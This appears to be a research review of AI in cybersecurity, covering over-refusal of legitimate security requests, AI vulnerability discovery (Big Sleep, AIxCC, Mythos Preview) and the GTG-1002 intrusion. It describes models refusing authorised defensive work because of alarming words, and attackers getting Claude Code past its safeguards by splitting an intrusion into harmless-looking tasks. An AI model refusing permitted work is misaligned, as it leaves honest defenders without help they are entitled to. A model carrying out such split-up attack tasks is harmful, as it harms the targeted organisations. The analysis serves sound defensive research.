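When attackers are rare, even a model that refuses only 15% of harmless requests can turn away many more honest users than attackers. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 people asking for security-related help are attackers. A model that refuses 72% of attack requests and 15% of harmless ones would turn away about 7 attackers and 149 honest users. The share of attackers is invented, but the result would be similar for any small share. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen sets of malicious-code requests, credits CyberSecEval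 2 with defining this measure of false refusals and notes that later test sets addressed the same trade-off between stopping attackers and helping honest users.

Models could refuse too much and too little at once. *RMCBench* (2024) gave 11 models 473 requests for malicious code, and they refused 29% on average. They refused 40% of requests that described the program in words, but only 12% of those that supplied malicious code and asked the model to complete or translate it. This gap would be expected if models reacted to alarming words, but the two tasks also differ in other ways. The first direct tests of what triggers refusals came only in 2026.

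### Easy targets

The agent experiments share a bias towards easy targets. The researchers needed free software that was simple to rebuild and let them tell clearly whether an attack had worked, so they mostly used small web applications and add-ons. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may be biased for this reason. A flaw in an obscure travel-journal website is far less dangerous than the Windows flaw that let WannaCry spread around the world, so success on the website is weak evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. In the tests without descriptions, the choice of targets probably made the models look better at finding flaws than they were.

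For forecasting, the bias mattered less than why the agents failed. GPT-4 had found five of the first 15 flaws unaided, and dividing the work among several agents roughly doubled its success on the next 14 without any change to the model. These results gave reason to expect that agents would need descriptions less over time, which made that need a weak basis for lasting safeguards. By February 2026, according to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% without descriptions on 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 tasks, and later models have exceeded all the 2024 scores.

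## Late 2024 and 2025: first real discoveries, and an AI-run intrusion with ordinary tools

In the 2024 tests, somebody already knew about every flaw the agents had to find. Over the next year, AI agents found flaws that the maintainers of widely used software did not know about, which strengthened the discovery view. In November 2025, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign in which its own model had done most of the hands-on work, using tools that anyone can download. This supported the opposing view, that the risk lies in attacks where AI reduces the work needed without any new exploit. It also cast doubt on the hope that models would recognise such attacks.

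### Big Sleep

Google Project Zero (2024) announced the first of these discoveries in November 2024. Big Sleep, an AI agent the team had built with Google DeepMind, had found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used free database program. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they heard about it, before the faulty code reached an official release, so users were never at risk.

The researchers gave the agent recent changes to the code, with the developers' notes, and asked whether related mistakes remained elsewhere, rather than asking it to search the whole program for any flaw. Human researchers often work this way, because a mistake in one place tends to be accompanied by similar ones elsewhere. In the successful run, the agent started from a change only loosely related to the flaw. It wrote test inputs, adjusted them when they failed and eventually crashed the program. The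 crash occurred because one function treated a special value, −1, as an ordinary position in a list and wrote data outside the list.

This was easier than an open-ended search, but harder than the 2024 tests. The usual automatic method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it crash. It had missed the flaw. Google's public fuzzing service did not cover the part of SQLite that contained it, and when the researchers aimed a fuzzer at that part themselves, it found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. They still thought that a fuzzer built specially for the target would probably find flaws at least as well as Big Sleep. They also gave no figure for how often the agent had searched and found nothing.

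A second SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, was more unusual because attackers apparently had it first. Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, described it in *A summer of security* as "known only to threat actors" until Big Sleep found it. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that its analysts had seen signs of attackers preparing a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. They passed the few clues they had to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack of this kind.

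If the account is right, AI can help with a flaw that only the attacker knows about, which faster patching can't address. Google refused to give SecurityWeek technical details, so outsiders can't tell how much of the discovery was the agent's work. The clues may have narrowed the search to a few lines of code or only to the right program. The flaw was also less dangerous than Google's word "critical" suggests. It scored 7.2 out of 10 for severity, and an attacker could use it only after finding a way to send their own database commands to an application.

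### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a much larger test. Its AI Cyber Challenge asked teams to build systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws, basing them on old ones but writing them afresh so that the answers would not be in a language model's training data. At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, according to DARPA (2024). They also found one real flaw, again in SQLite.

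Seven of the 42 teams reached the final a year later. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86%, up from 37% at the semifinal) and patched 43 (68%, up from 25%). They also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, 12 of them patched.

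DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, not per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines a task as any one success: a proof that a flaw existed, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report, or a bundle linking these. The teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on language models. At $152 each, that comes to about 2,360 successes, so the count must include many for the same flaws. Dividing the total by the 72 different flaws DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per flaw. This is well below the $30,000 that Ablon and Bogart estimated for the labour behind a zero-day exploit, but the systems only had to prove that a flaw existed, and the $5,000 excludes the cost of building them.

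The score also overstates what the language models added. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same software under ideal conditions, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists found 22 that it missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of that gain. For 15 of those 22, the system was given a recent change to the code that contained the flaw. Like the agents of 2024, these systems did better when they knew where to look, though a list of changed lines is much less informative than a description of the flaw.

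The patches arrived in 45 minutes on average, but many were wrong. The winning system's patches were correct 84% of the time, and another finalist's only 23%. Zhang and colleagues also tested two simpler patching agents and had people review the patches that passed every automatic check. The reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without correcting the underlying mistake, and others changed what the program did. This is a mixed result for the patching-and-access view, because AI can draft a repair within an hour, but somebody has to check it and owners still have to install it.

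Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists kept looking for flaws after the competition, with prize money from DARPA as an incentive, and had found another 83 by March 2026. A rule that made models refuse to look for unknown flaws would have prevented all of this work. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI instead donated model credits to the teams. The finalists also agreed to publish their systems for anyone to use, including attackers.

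### The GTG-1002 campaign

None of these discoveries involved an attacker using AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gave the first detailed account of a large AI-run intrusion. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributed it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group got into a handful of the about 30 organisations it targeted, which included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

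The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. People chose the targets, and Claude mapped the networks, looked for flaws, wrote exploit code, tested stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People stepped in perhaps four to six times per campaign, for example to approve the move from scouting to attacking. In one sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. Anthropic says that at its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second.

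Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its claims.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools for security testing, such as network scanners and password crackers, and the code it wrote mostly connected them to Claude. It gave Claude the work as separate tasks that each looked harmless.

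The campaign doesn't fit neatly into either view of where the danger lies. Claude did find flaws, but in the targets' own systems, and the one example Anthropic describes was of a familiar type. A system's owner may not know about such a flaw, but it exposes only that organisation. Anthropic reports no zero-day in widely used software.

Some outsiders doubted the account. In CyberScoop, the security researcher Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the traces that would let other organisations check for the same intruder. Beaumont added that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf" and that defenders could already detect them. Klein of Anthropic replied that the company shares such traces privately. Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Live Science, thought the campaign looked more like "a hybrid model" of people and AI than a largely autonomous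 attack. The estimate of 80% to 90% measures the amount of work, and the few decisions people made may have mattered more than the time they took. But even a much lower figure would mean that a capable group had used a commercial model for a large part of an intrusion.

### Known tools without markers

GTG-1002 shows why a model may fail to recognise known attack methods, which the reuse view assumes it can do. The attackers used network scanners and password crackers. Honest security testers use the same kinds of tools every day, so the tools' names are at best weak signs of an attack.

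Lukošiūtė and Swanda had already measured how much the wording matters in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (February 2025). They wrote 100 requests for help with known techniques from the catalogue of attackers' methods that Meta's tests had also used, each in one version that revealed a malicious purpose and one in neutral language. For comparison, they tried 40 blunt requests from an existing safety test, such as an order to explain how to break into people's accounts. The first three columns of figures show how often each model complied.

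| Model | Blunt requests | Own requests, purpose revealed | Own requests, neutral wording | Correct answers to the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 64% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 68% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 81% | 90% | 33% |

The blunt requests asked for different things, so the fairest comparison is between two versions of the same request. Even then, the neutral version contained more technical detail, which may explain part of the difference. High compliance is not necessarily a failure, because many of the neutral requests are dual-use. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that refusals cannot prevent this kind of misuse and would often be an overreaction.

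A model can therefore refuse to write named ransomware and still help with much of an ordinary intrusion. Anthropic says it eventually detected the GTG-1002 attack because the activity was sustained, which suggests watching what an account does over time. Linder and colleagues cite the campaign as a warning about refusal rules that judge one request at a time.

### Which stage AI makes cheaper

Big Sleep and GTG-1002 represent two ways AI can help an attacker, by finding the flaw or by doing the labour. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) offer a way to compare them, developed at Google DeepMind. They divide an attack into seven stages, estimate the cost of each and assess which stages AI makes cheaper. They call any stage that accounts for at least 10% of the total cost a bottleneck. Testers then give a model tasks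 that resemble the bottlenecks and measure how much time or skill it saves.

If stage i costs cᵢ without AI, and a fraction fᵢ of that cost remains with AI, the attack costs

c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c₇f₇

AI can't save an attacker more on one stage of an attack than that stage cost without it. If phishing emails are 2% of the budget, a model that writes perfect ones for free cuts the total by only 2%.

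Suppose a group wants to break into one company. The table gives invented costs in dollars. In the first pair of columns, the group builds a new exploit, and AI cuts the cost of building it by 80%. In the second pair, the group uses free tools, and AI cuts the cost of everything else by 80%.

| Stage | New exploit, no AI | New exploit, AI helps build it | Free tools, no AI | Free tools, AI does most of the labour |
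|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance (studying the target) | 15,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
| Weaponisation (preparing exploit and malware) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Delivery | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Exploitation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Installation | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 600 |
| Command and control (steering the malware) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
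| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 52,000 | 12,000 |

Help with the exploit cuts the attack's total cost by 40%. Weaponisation falls from half of the cost to a sixth, and reconnaissance becomes the most expensive stage. Help with the labour cuts the total cost by 77% and requires no new exploit.

The number of victims also matters, because a group can reuse an exploit but has to repeat the other stages for each target. Attacking 30 companies with one new exploit would cost $1.55 million without AI. Cheaper exploit-building would reduce this only to $1.51 million, while cheaper labour would reduce it to $350,000. The result is reversed for a worm, which spreads without further work, so nearly all the cost is in making it. On these numbers, AI labour matters most for campaigns like GTG-1002, and AI discovery for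 attacks that can reach many machines at once.

For Rodriguez and colleagues' estimates, ten security experts at Google judged how much time and money a typical colleague would need to repeat 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds, without AI. Weaponisation was a bottleneck in nine of the 13 and accounted for 36% of the cost on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and accounted for 19%. This gives the discovery view some support, since the worst attacks were expensive to prepare. But weaponisation includes writing malware as well as exploits, so the 36% doesn't show how much was spent on finding unknown flaws.

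They then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, on 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11. It did best at avoiding detection and similar tasks (40%) and worst at exploiting flaws (6%), where it tended to fall back on generic strategies. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the AI of early 2025 mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, but no breakthrough abilities. GTG-1002, six months later, fit that description well. The scores were bound to date quickly, but the method still works with new scores as models improve.

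### From capability to risk

Making an attack cheaper does not necessarily make it more frequent or more harmful. Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that capability tests cover only part of a risk assessment, which should also estimate how often attackers will use an ability and how much harm will follow. Adoption depends on whether AI cuts costs, allows many attacks at once, needs little skill and helps to evade defences. Harm depends on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and whether it enables people who could not attack before.

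Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing scam emails by late 2022, and researchers expected a surge. The FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a sudden drop that year and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. Writing the emails had probably never been the bottleneck. Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that slow adoption could also explain the figures.

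Lukošiūtė and Swanda applied the same questions to their own experiment. They rated the risk as moderate, even though the models complied with at least 90% of the neutral requests. A chatbot that answers technical questions speeds up people who already know what they are doing, but it doesn't make new attacks possible or let one person attack many targets at once. They warned that automating the work after a break-in would be more serious, because it would save labour and let attackers operate on a larger scale, and GTG-1002 automated that work within the year.

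The main objection is that nobody can reliably predict which abilities attackers will adopt, so it is safer to test widely and treat a high score as an early warning. Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their list of factors is incomplete, but answer that researchers have limited time and must set priorities. The events of 2025 support both sides. Anyone who dismissed agents because attackers were not yet using them would have had little warning of GTG-1002. But despite its automation, the campaign led to only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and Anthropic reported no damage near the threshold for catastrophe. Because the campaign was run by a well-resourced group, it was also weak evidence about whether ordinary criminals would adopt AI in the same way.

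## February and March 2026: tests of what refusals react to

GTG-1002 got help from Claude by making each task look harmless. Two studies in early 2026 examined how much a model's decision to refuse depends on how the user presents the request.

In February, Linder and colleagues published two requests to search a company's cloud storage for passwords and keys, copy any that turned up and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused one request and complied with the other. According to Irregular, the requests differed only in the purpose the user stated. Three leading models also refused to help collect users' posts from websites that block automated visitors, which would normally be less serious than stealing passwords and hiding the evidence. That request used words such as "decrypt" and "bypass".

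A few examples can't show how often this happens. A larger study followed in March.

### Requests from a student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend working computer systems against professional attackers. The organisers had authorised all this work, so the paper treated every refusal as a mistake. It studied three models from 2024.

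The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open model Llama 3.3 6.6%. The refusal rate was highest for system hardening (making a computer's settings safer), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis at 34.3%, vulnerability assessment at 22.7% and incident response at 18.9%. The models refused no requests to analyse logs.

Campbell and colleagues also drew up a list of 11 security-sensitive words, including "exploit", "payload" and "bypass". The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained at least one of them and 11.2% of the rest. They also refused more often when students claimed authority by mentioning the competition or saying that they were on the defending team (21.8%, compared with 11.6% when they didn't). The refusal rate reached 50% for requests that contained both a listed word and a claim of authority.

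Campbell and colleagues conclude that models refuse any request that resembles a harmful one, without reasoning about the sender's intent. They suggest that models may distrust claims of authority because attackers often make false ones. Such refusals can harm defenders in a real emergency. When the AI company Hugging Face investigated a break-in to its own systems, its usual cloud model refused the forensic work, and switching to an open model delayed the response, according to Cisco Talos' *The Safety Penalty*.

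### How much the words explain

Campbell and colleagues got the 2.72 ratio by sorting their whole collection of requests by whether a listed security-sensitive word appeared, rather than by comparing two wordings of each request. Their abstract calls the requests without such words "semantically equivalent neutral requests", but a student who writes "payload" is probably asking for something different from a student who wants to set up a firewall, so the ratio mixes the effect of the word with the effect of the task.

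The listed words were also too rare to explain most of the refusals. If a share p of the requests contained one, the published rates give

30.5p + 11.2(1 − p) = 12.2

so p is about 5%, or roughly 120 requests. The models refused about 36 of those. The other 255 or so refusals, nearly nine in ten, were of requests with none of the 11 words. The same arithmetic suggests that only about ten requests contained both a listed word and a claim of authority, so the 50% refusal rate rests on about five refusals.

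Campbell and colleagues found something similar when they trained simple programs to predict which requests the models had refused. They scored each program by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random refused request above a random answered one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A program given only the listed words and the claims of authority scored 0.572. One that used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's overall meaning, scored 0.827.

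They infer that models react to similarity in meaning rather than to single words. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a blog post about the study, instead blames "surface-level lexical cues", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.572. The embedding result also doesn't settle whether the models reason about intent. Requests that really are riskier also resemble one another, so a model that carefully weighed each request's risk could produce the same pattern. For example, one student asked for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network. This was legitimate practice for the competition, but a human expert who knew nothing about the sender might have hesitated too.

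Some of the refusals may not have been refusals. Campbell and colleagues detected them by searching the answers for set phrases, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful explanation of a virus could contain either phrase, so the method may have inflated the refusal rate, especially for malware analysis. In a check of 200 answers, the phrase search counted 50% as refusals, while human reviewers counted 35%. Campbell and colleagues accept that their rates are upper limits. They also sorted requests into tasks by keyword, and the task alone predicted refusals little better than guessing (0.569). This suggests that few requests belonged to the tasks with the highest refusal rates, so the 43.8% for system hardening may rest on a small number of requests.

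The finding about authority has a different weakness. Users may be more likely to claim authority when they know that a request looks dangerous, so the apparent danger may cause the refusal rather than the claim. Campbell and colleagues tried to rule this out by having a model remove the claims from refused requests while keeping the security terms. The refusal rate for that group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But they rewrote only requests that the models had already refused, so the rate could not have risen. Models don't always answer the same request the same way, and some of the refused requests might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The researchers don't report sending the refused requests again unchanged, which would have shown how much of the drop came from this variation.

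Experiments that changed the wording but kept the task give better evidence that wording causes refusals. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita added unrelated danger words, and refusals rose in all eight models they tested. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found that models complied more often with neutral versions of the same requests. Together with the pair from Linder and colleagues, these results make it very likely that wording affects refusals by itself. The competition data show that honest defenders run into such refusals in practice, but they are much weaker evidence that models can't reason about intent, especially since all three models date from 2024.

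### Refused defenders and missed attackers

None of the 2,390 requests came from an attacker, so the study can't show how well refusals work against attackers. Suppose models refuse 30% of defenders who use a listed word. The word is a useful marker if models refuse 90% of attackers who use it, though many honest users are refused too, but it is useless if they refuse only 30% of those attackers. The competition data fit both cases equally well.

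A model can refuse too many defenders and still fail to catch many attackers. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (2025), a paper on AI safety in general, attributes both mistakes to models giving too much weight to how risky a request sounds and too little to what would happen if they answered it.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) reports both mistakes in newer models. The researchers asked eight models, working as agents, to test websites for flaws. In one setting, the target was a crude dummy site that appeared under a real organisation's address. An attack on it would have hurt nobody, but four models refused at least 99% of the time and two others refused 70% and 85% of the time. In a more realistic setting, built around the real websites of organisations such as hospitals and power companies, six of the eight refused at most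 5% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every dummy site and none of the realistic ones. GPT-5.2 refused most often in the realistic setting, 62% of the time.

The instructions also seem to have differed between the settings, so the websites alone may not explain the change. The result is still poor for refusals, because most of the models could often tell that a realistic site was genuine and went ahead anyway. Models examined the target first and then refused, as Jones and colleagues wanted, in only 18 of 800 runs. The researchers tested only websites, and they note that internal systems are more dangerous targets.

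To fix this, they suggest that agents judge the target. Agents would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide the remaining cases by context, which they acknowledge make up most security work. This would cover many of the places where an attack could kill people. But an agent can't reliably check whether a user has permission, so it would also refuse to help a hospital's own security testers.

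Newer models refuse fewer plainly honest requests. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, September 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on real questions from a public security forum. In one part of the study, the models gave full help in 199 of 200 trials with questions that experts considered benign, and in 102 of 200 trials with questions they considered high-risk. Most of the people who posted the high-risk questions may have been honest, so the 102 trials are not a count of attackers helped. The experts chose benign questions whose purpose was clear, but a student in the middle of an attack may not stop to explain, so the problem in the competition may remain.

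Yang and colleagues also found that models often held back help without refusing. In 400 trials with ambiguous questions, the models gave full help 301 times, gave partial help 76 times and refused nine times. The provider's systems blocked the other 14. Counting only the models' refusals would have missed 90 of the 99 trials in which the user received less than full help.

### Five dimensions instead of a stated purpose

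Linder and colleagues propose ignoring the stated purpose and judging what the answer would do. They rate each request on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would carry out | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; primary execution |
| Offensive risk | How much harm could follow if the sender were an attacker | Low; medium; high |
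| Technical complexity | How much expertise the answer contains | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
| Defensive benefit | How much the answer would improve the user's security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users would ask for this | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

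To develop the dimensions, security experts wrote requests ranging from harmless to malicious, rated them, and searched for pairs that had the same ratings but seemed to deserve different decisions. When they found such a pair, they added or refined a dimension.

Two of Lukošiūtė and Swanda's requests ask how to make a program run automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. The standard catalogues of attack methods put both in the same category, but Linder and colleagues rate them differently. They rate the Windows request as low-risk, apprentice-level and quite common, since administrators do this all the time. They rate the Cisco request as medium-risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders.

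Under this system, both versions of the cloud-storage request get the same ratings. The experts judged that the answer would contribute meaningfully to an attack, with moderate risk and limited defensive benefit, and that honest users would seldom ask for it. Attackers would no longer benefit from telling a false story, and defenders would lose any benefit from telling a true one, though the competition data suggest that benefit may have been small.

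### Where the decision flips

A developer also needs a policy for turning the ratings into a decision. Linder and colleagues give three examples without recommending any of them. The strictest allows a request only if its offensive risk is low and its defensive benefit is at least moderate. The other two use all five dimensions and differ in how permissive they are.

Suppose a user has the private source code of a commercial product and makes three requests in a row. The first is to scan the code for common flaws and suggest repairs, the second is to write an exploit for one of the flaws, and the third is to find other companies' servers with that flaw and adapt the exploit to them. The ratings in the table are illustrative, but they match combinations for which Linder and colleagues published decisions.

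| | Scan the code | Write an exploit | Find targets and adapt the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | None or almost none | Meaningful | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | Low | Medium | High |
| Technical complexity | Practitioner | Practitioner | Expert |
| Defensive benefit | Significant | Moderate | Negligible |
| Expected frequency | Quite common | Quite uncommon | Quite uncommon |
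| Strict policy | Allow | Refuse | Refuse |
| Permissive policy | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

The strict policy switches from helping to refusing at the exploit, because the risk is no longer low. The permissive policy switches one step later, when the work turns to other people's servers. An honest tester may need the exploit to convince colleagues that a flaw is serious, and only the permissive policy would allow it.

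Both policies allow the scan, whether the user owns the code or has stolen it. If the scan finds a flaw that nobody else knows about, a skilled thief could write the exploit without help. A stricter rule could block the scan too, but it would block it for the owner as well as the thief.

Each policy also produces some decisions that are hard to defend. The strict one refuses to review the security settings of a company's domain names because the experts rated the task's risk as medium, even though it contributes almost nothing to an attack and has significant defensive benefit. Linder and colleagues acknowledge that this policy would block many useful requests. The permissive one allows a request to stop security alerts about data transfers to a chosen range of addresses outside working hours, which would be very useful to someone stealing data.

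### Disputed labels and split requests

The decisions are only as reliable as the ratings, and experts disagree about those. Linder and colleagues report that their raters could not agree whether extracting data from a file of Windows account passwords takes an apprentice or a practitioner. That dispute wouldn't matter under the strict policy, which ignores complexity, but a dispute about risk would. If a second expert rated the exploit in the example as low-risk because few people have the source code, the strict rule as stated would allow it. However, Linder and colleagues' table of decisions lists a refusal for another request with low risk and moderate benefit, which doesn't quite fit the rule.

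Frequency is probably the hardest dimension to rate. Two requests in the same table differ only in whether honest use is rated quite common or quite uncommon, and the middle policy allows the first and refuses the second. Linder and colleagues call this rating highly subjective and would prefer to base it on data about what users ask.

Nobody can rate millions of requests a day by hand. Linder and colleagues had experts rate requests and left automation to future work. A developer could train a classifier on the experts' labels, but would have to check that its ratings stay the same when only a request's wording changes.

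The framework's most serious limit is that it judges each request alone. In the example, the third request is easy to refuse because it mentions both the exploit and other companies' servers. If the user asked separately for a list of companies that use the product, that request would look like market research. Linder and colleagues therefore regard judging single requests as necessary but not sufficient.

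Judging the whole conversation would help with some split requests, but it also creates new errors. Yang and colleagues found that models gave full help with the same ambiguous questions between 58% and 81% of the time, depending on the preceding conversation, compared with 75% when the question came alone. In another test, where the conversation worked towards the task in steps, full help with high-risk questions fell from 102 of 200 trials to 64, but help with benign questions also fell, from 199 to 180. Two of the eight models became more helpful overall. Even a model that judged every conversation correctly would have no access to what the same person had asked from another account or asked another company's model.

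## February to May 2026: AI finds unknown flaws in large numbers

While these researchers were studying refusals, AI models became much better at finding unknown flaws, a task for which refusals are poorly suited. Between January and May 2026, AI companies reported thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, showing that AI could find them in large numbers, as the discovery view assumes. It was less clear how many of these flaws an attacker could use, or whether people could fix them fast enough.

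### How a model searches for a flaw

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it had not specifically trained for hacking. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe putting a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and asking the model, with a prompt of about a paragraph, to find a security vulnerability.

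The model first rated every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then took one file each, starting with the highest-rated, so that they would not all find the same flaw. Each copy read the code to identify a possible flaw, such as having no limit on the size of an incoming message, then ran the program to test for it. It repeated this until it produced a proof of concept or stopped without one. Another copy then read the resulting report and judged whether the flaw was real and would affect more than a few users.

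Anthropic mostly searched for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space meant for it. A standard checking tool detects these while the program runs, which confirms that an error reported by a model is real. Logic errors are harder to confirm, because the program keeps running normally while it does something its owner didn't intend. Anthropic's counts are therefore weak evidence of how well models find logic errors.

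Fuzzers also find memory errors, but by trial and error, without analysing what the code is meant to do. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues illustrate the difference with examples from Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. In Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files, the model tried fuzzing and then reading the code, and neither worked. It then searched the history of changes, found an earlier security fix and identified another place that needed the same one. In cgif, a library for GIF images, the programmers had assumed that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. The model identified this assumption and used the workings of the compression method to build an image for which it was false. A fuzzer could run every line of cgif and still miss the flaw, because only a very particular sequence of operations triggers it.

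The security researcher Ptacek, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), thinks finding flaws may suit language models better than any other programming problem. Flaws follow patterns, many examples are public, and a model can test each guess immediately.

A user could start much the same search without a marker by asking the model to "check this file for mistakes". Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with probes, an additional safeguard that measures activity inside the model as it writes an answer. A probe might well detect that the model is searching for flaws, but it probably couldn't detect whether the user has a right to the code.

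### OpenSSL and Claude Opus 4.6

On 27 January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, released fixes for 12 flaws. *OpenSSL Security Advisory* (Mraz, 2026) credits researchers at the security company AISLE with reporting all 12, and AISLE (2026) says AI found them. *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes the company as saying it also found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws that received CVE numbers in 2025.

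OpenSSL's developers rated one flaw high severity, one moderate and ten low. Their ratings are more reliable than a finder's would be. The high-severity flaw could let an attacker crash a program with a malformed message, or possibly run code on the machine. Several of the others could only crash programs that used uncommon functions. The advisory credits people rather than software, so it doesn't show how much of the search AISLE's staff left to the AI.

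In early February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. The model removed duplicates and minor crashes, and human researchers then confirmed every flaw. Anthropic and the people it had hired judged the severity. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* that Opus 4.6 also found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes the browser, judged the severity of these flaws itself and rated 14 of them high, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

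### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Opus 4.6 was good at finding flaws but poor at exploiting them. When Anthropic asked it to exploit the flaws it had found in the part of Firefox that runs websites' code, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. The test left out some of the browser's usual protections. Anthropic also ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and graded the worst crash on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth, complete control of the program, ten times.

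Users did not need to be experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for a way to run code on a machine remotely, and had a working exploit the next morning. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to build complete attack chains concerned them most. One of the model's browser exploits combined four flaws.

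Anthropic therefore did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox.

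### Candidates, confirmed flaws and published records

Large totals can mix flaws that people have checked with flaws that only a model has reported. Anthropic gives separate figures for each stage of its search, which covered more than 1,000 open-source projects by May. The May column below includes only flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The November column, from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), covers all severities and includes flaws found by other Claude models.

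| Stage | 22 May 2026, high or critical | 2 November 2026, all severities |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from the model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | Not stated |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |
| Published records | 65 advisories | 230 CVE entries and 503 GitHub advisories |

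A flaw can have both a CVE entry and a GitHub advisory, so adding the last two figures would count some flaws twice. By November, the reported flaws also included 3,225 that no outside reviewer had checked. Anthropic sends these directly to maintainers, some of whom ask for unreviewed findings.

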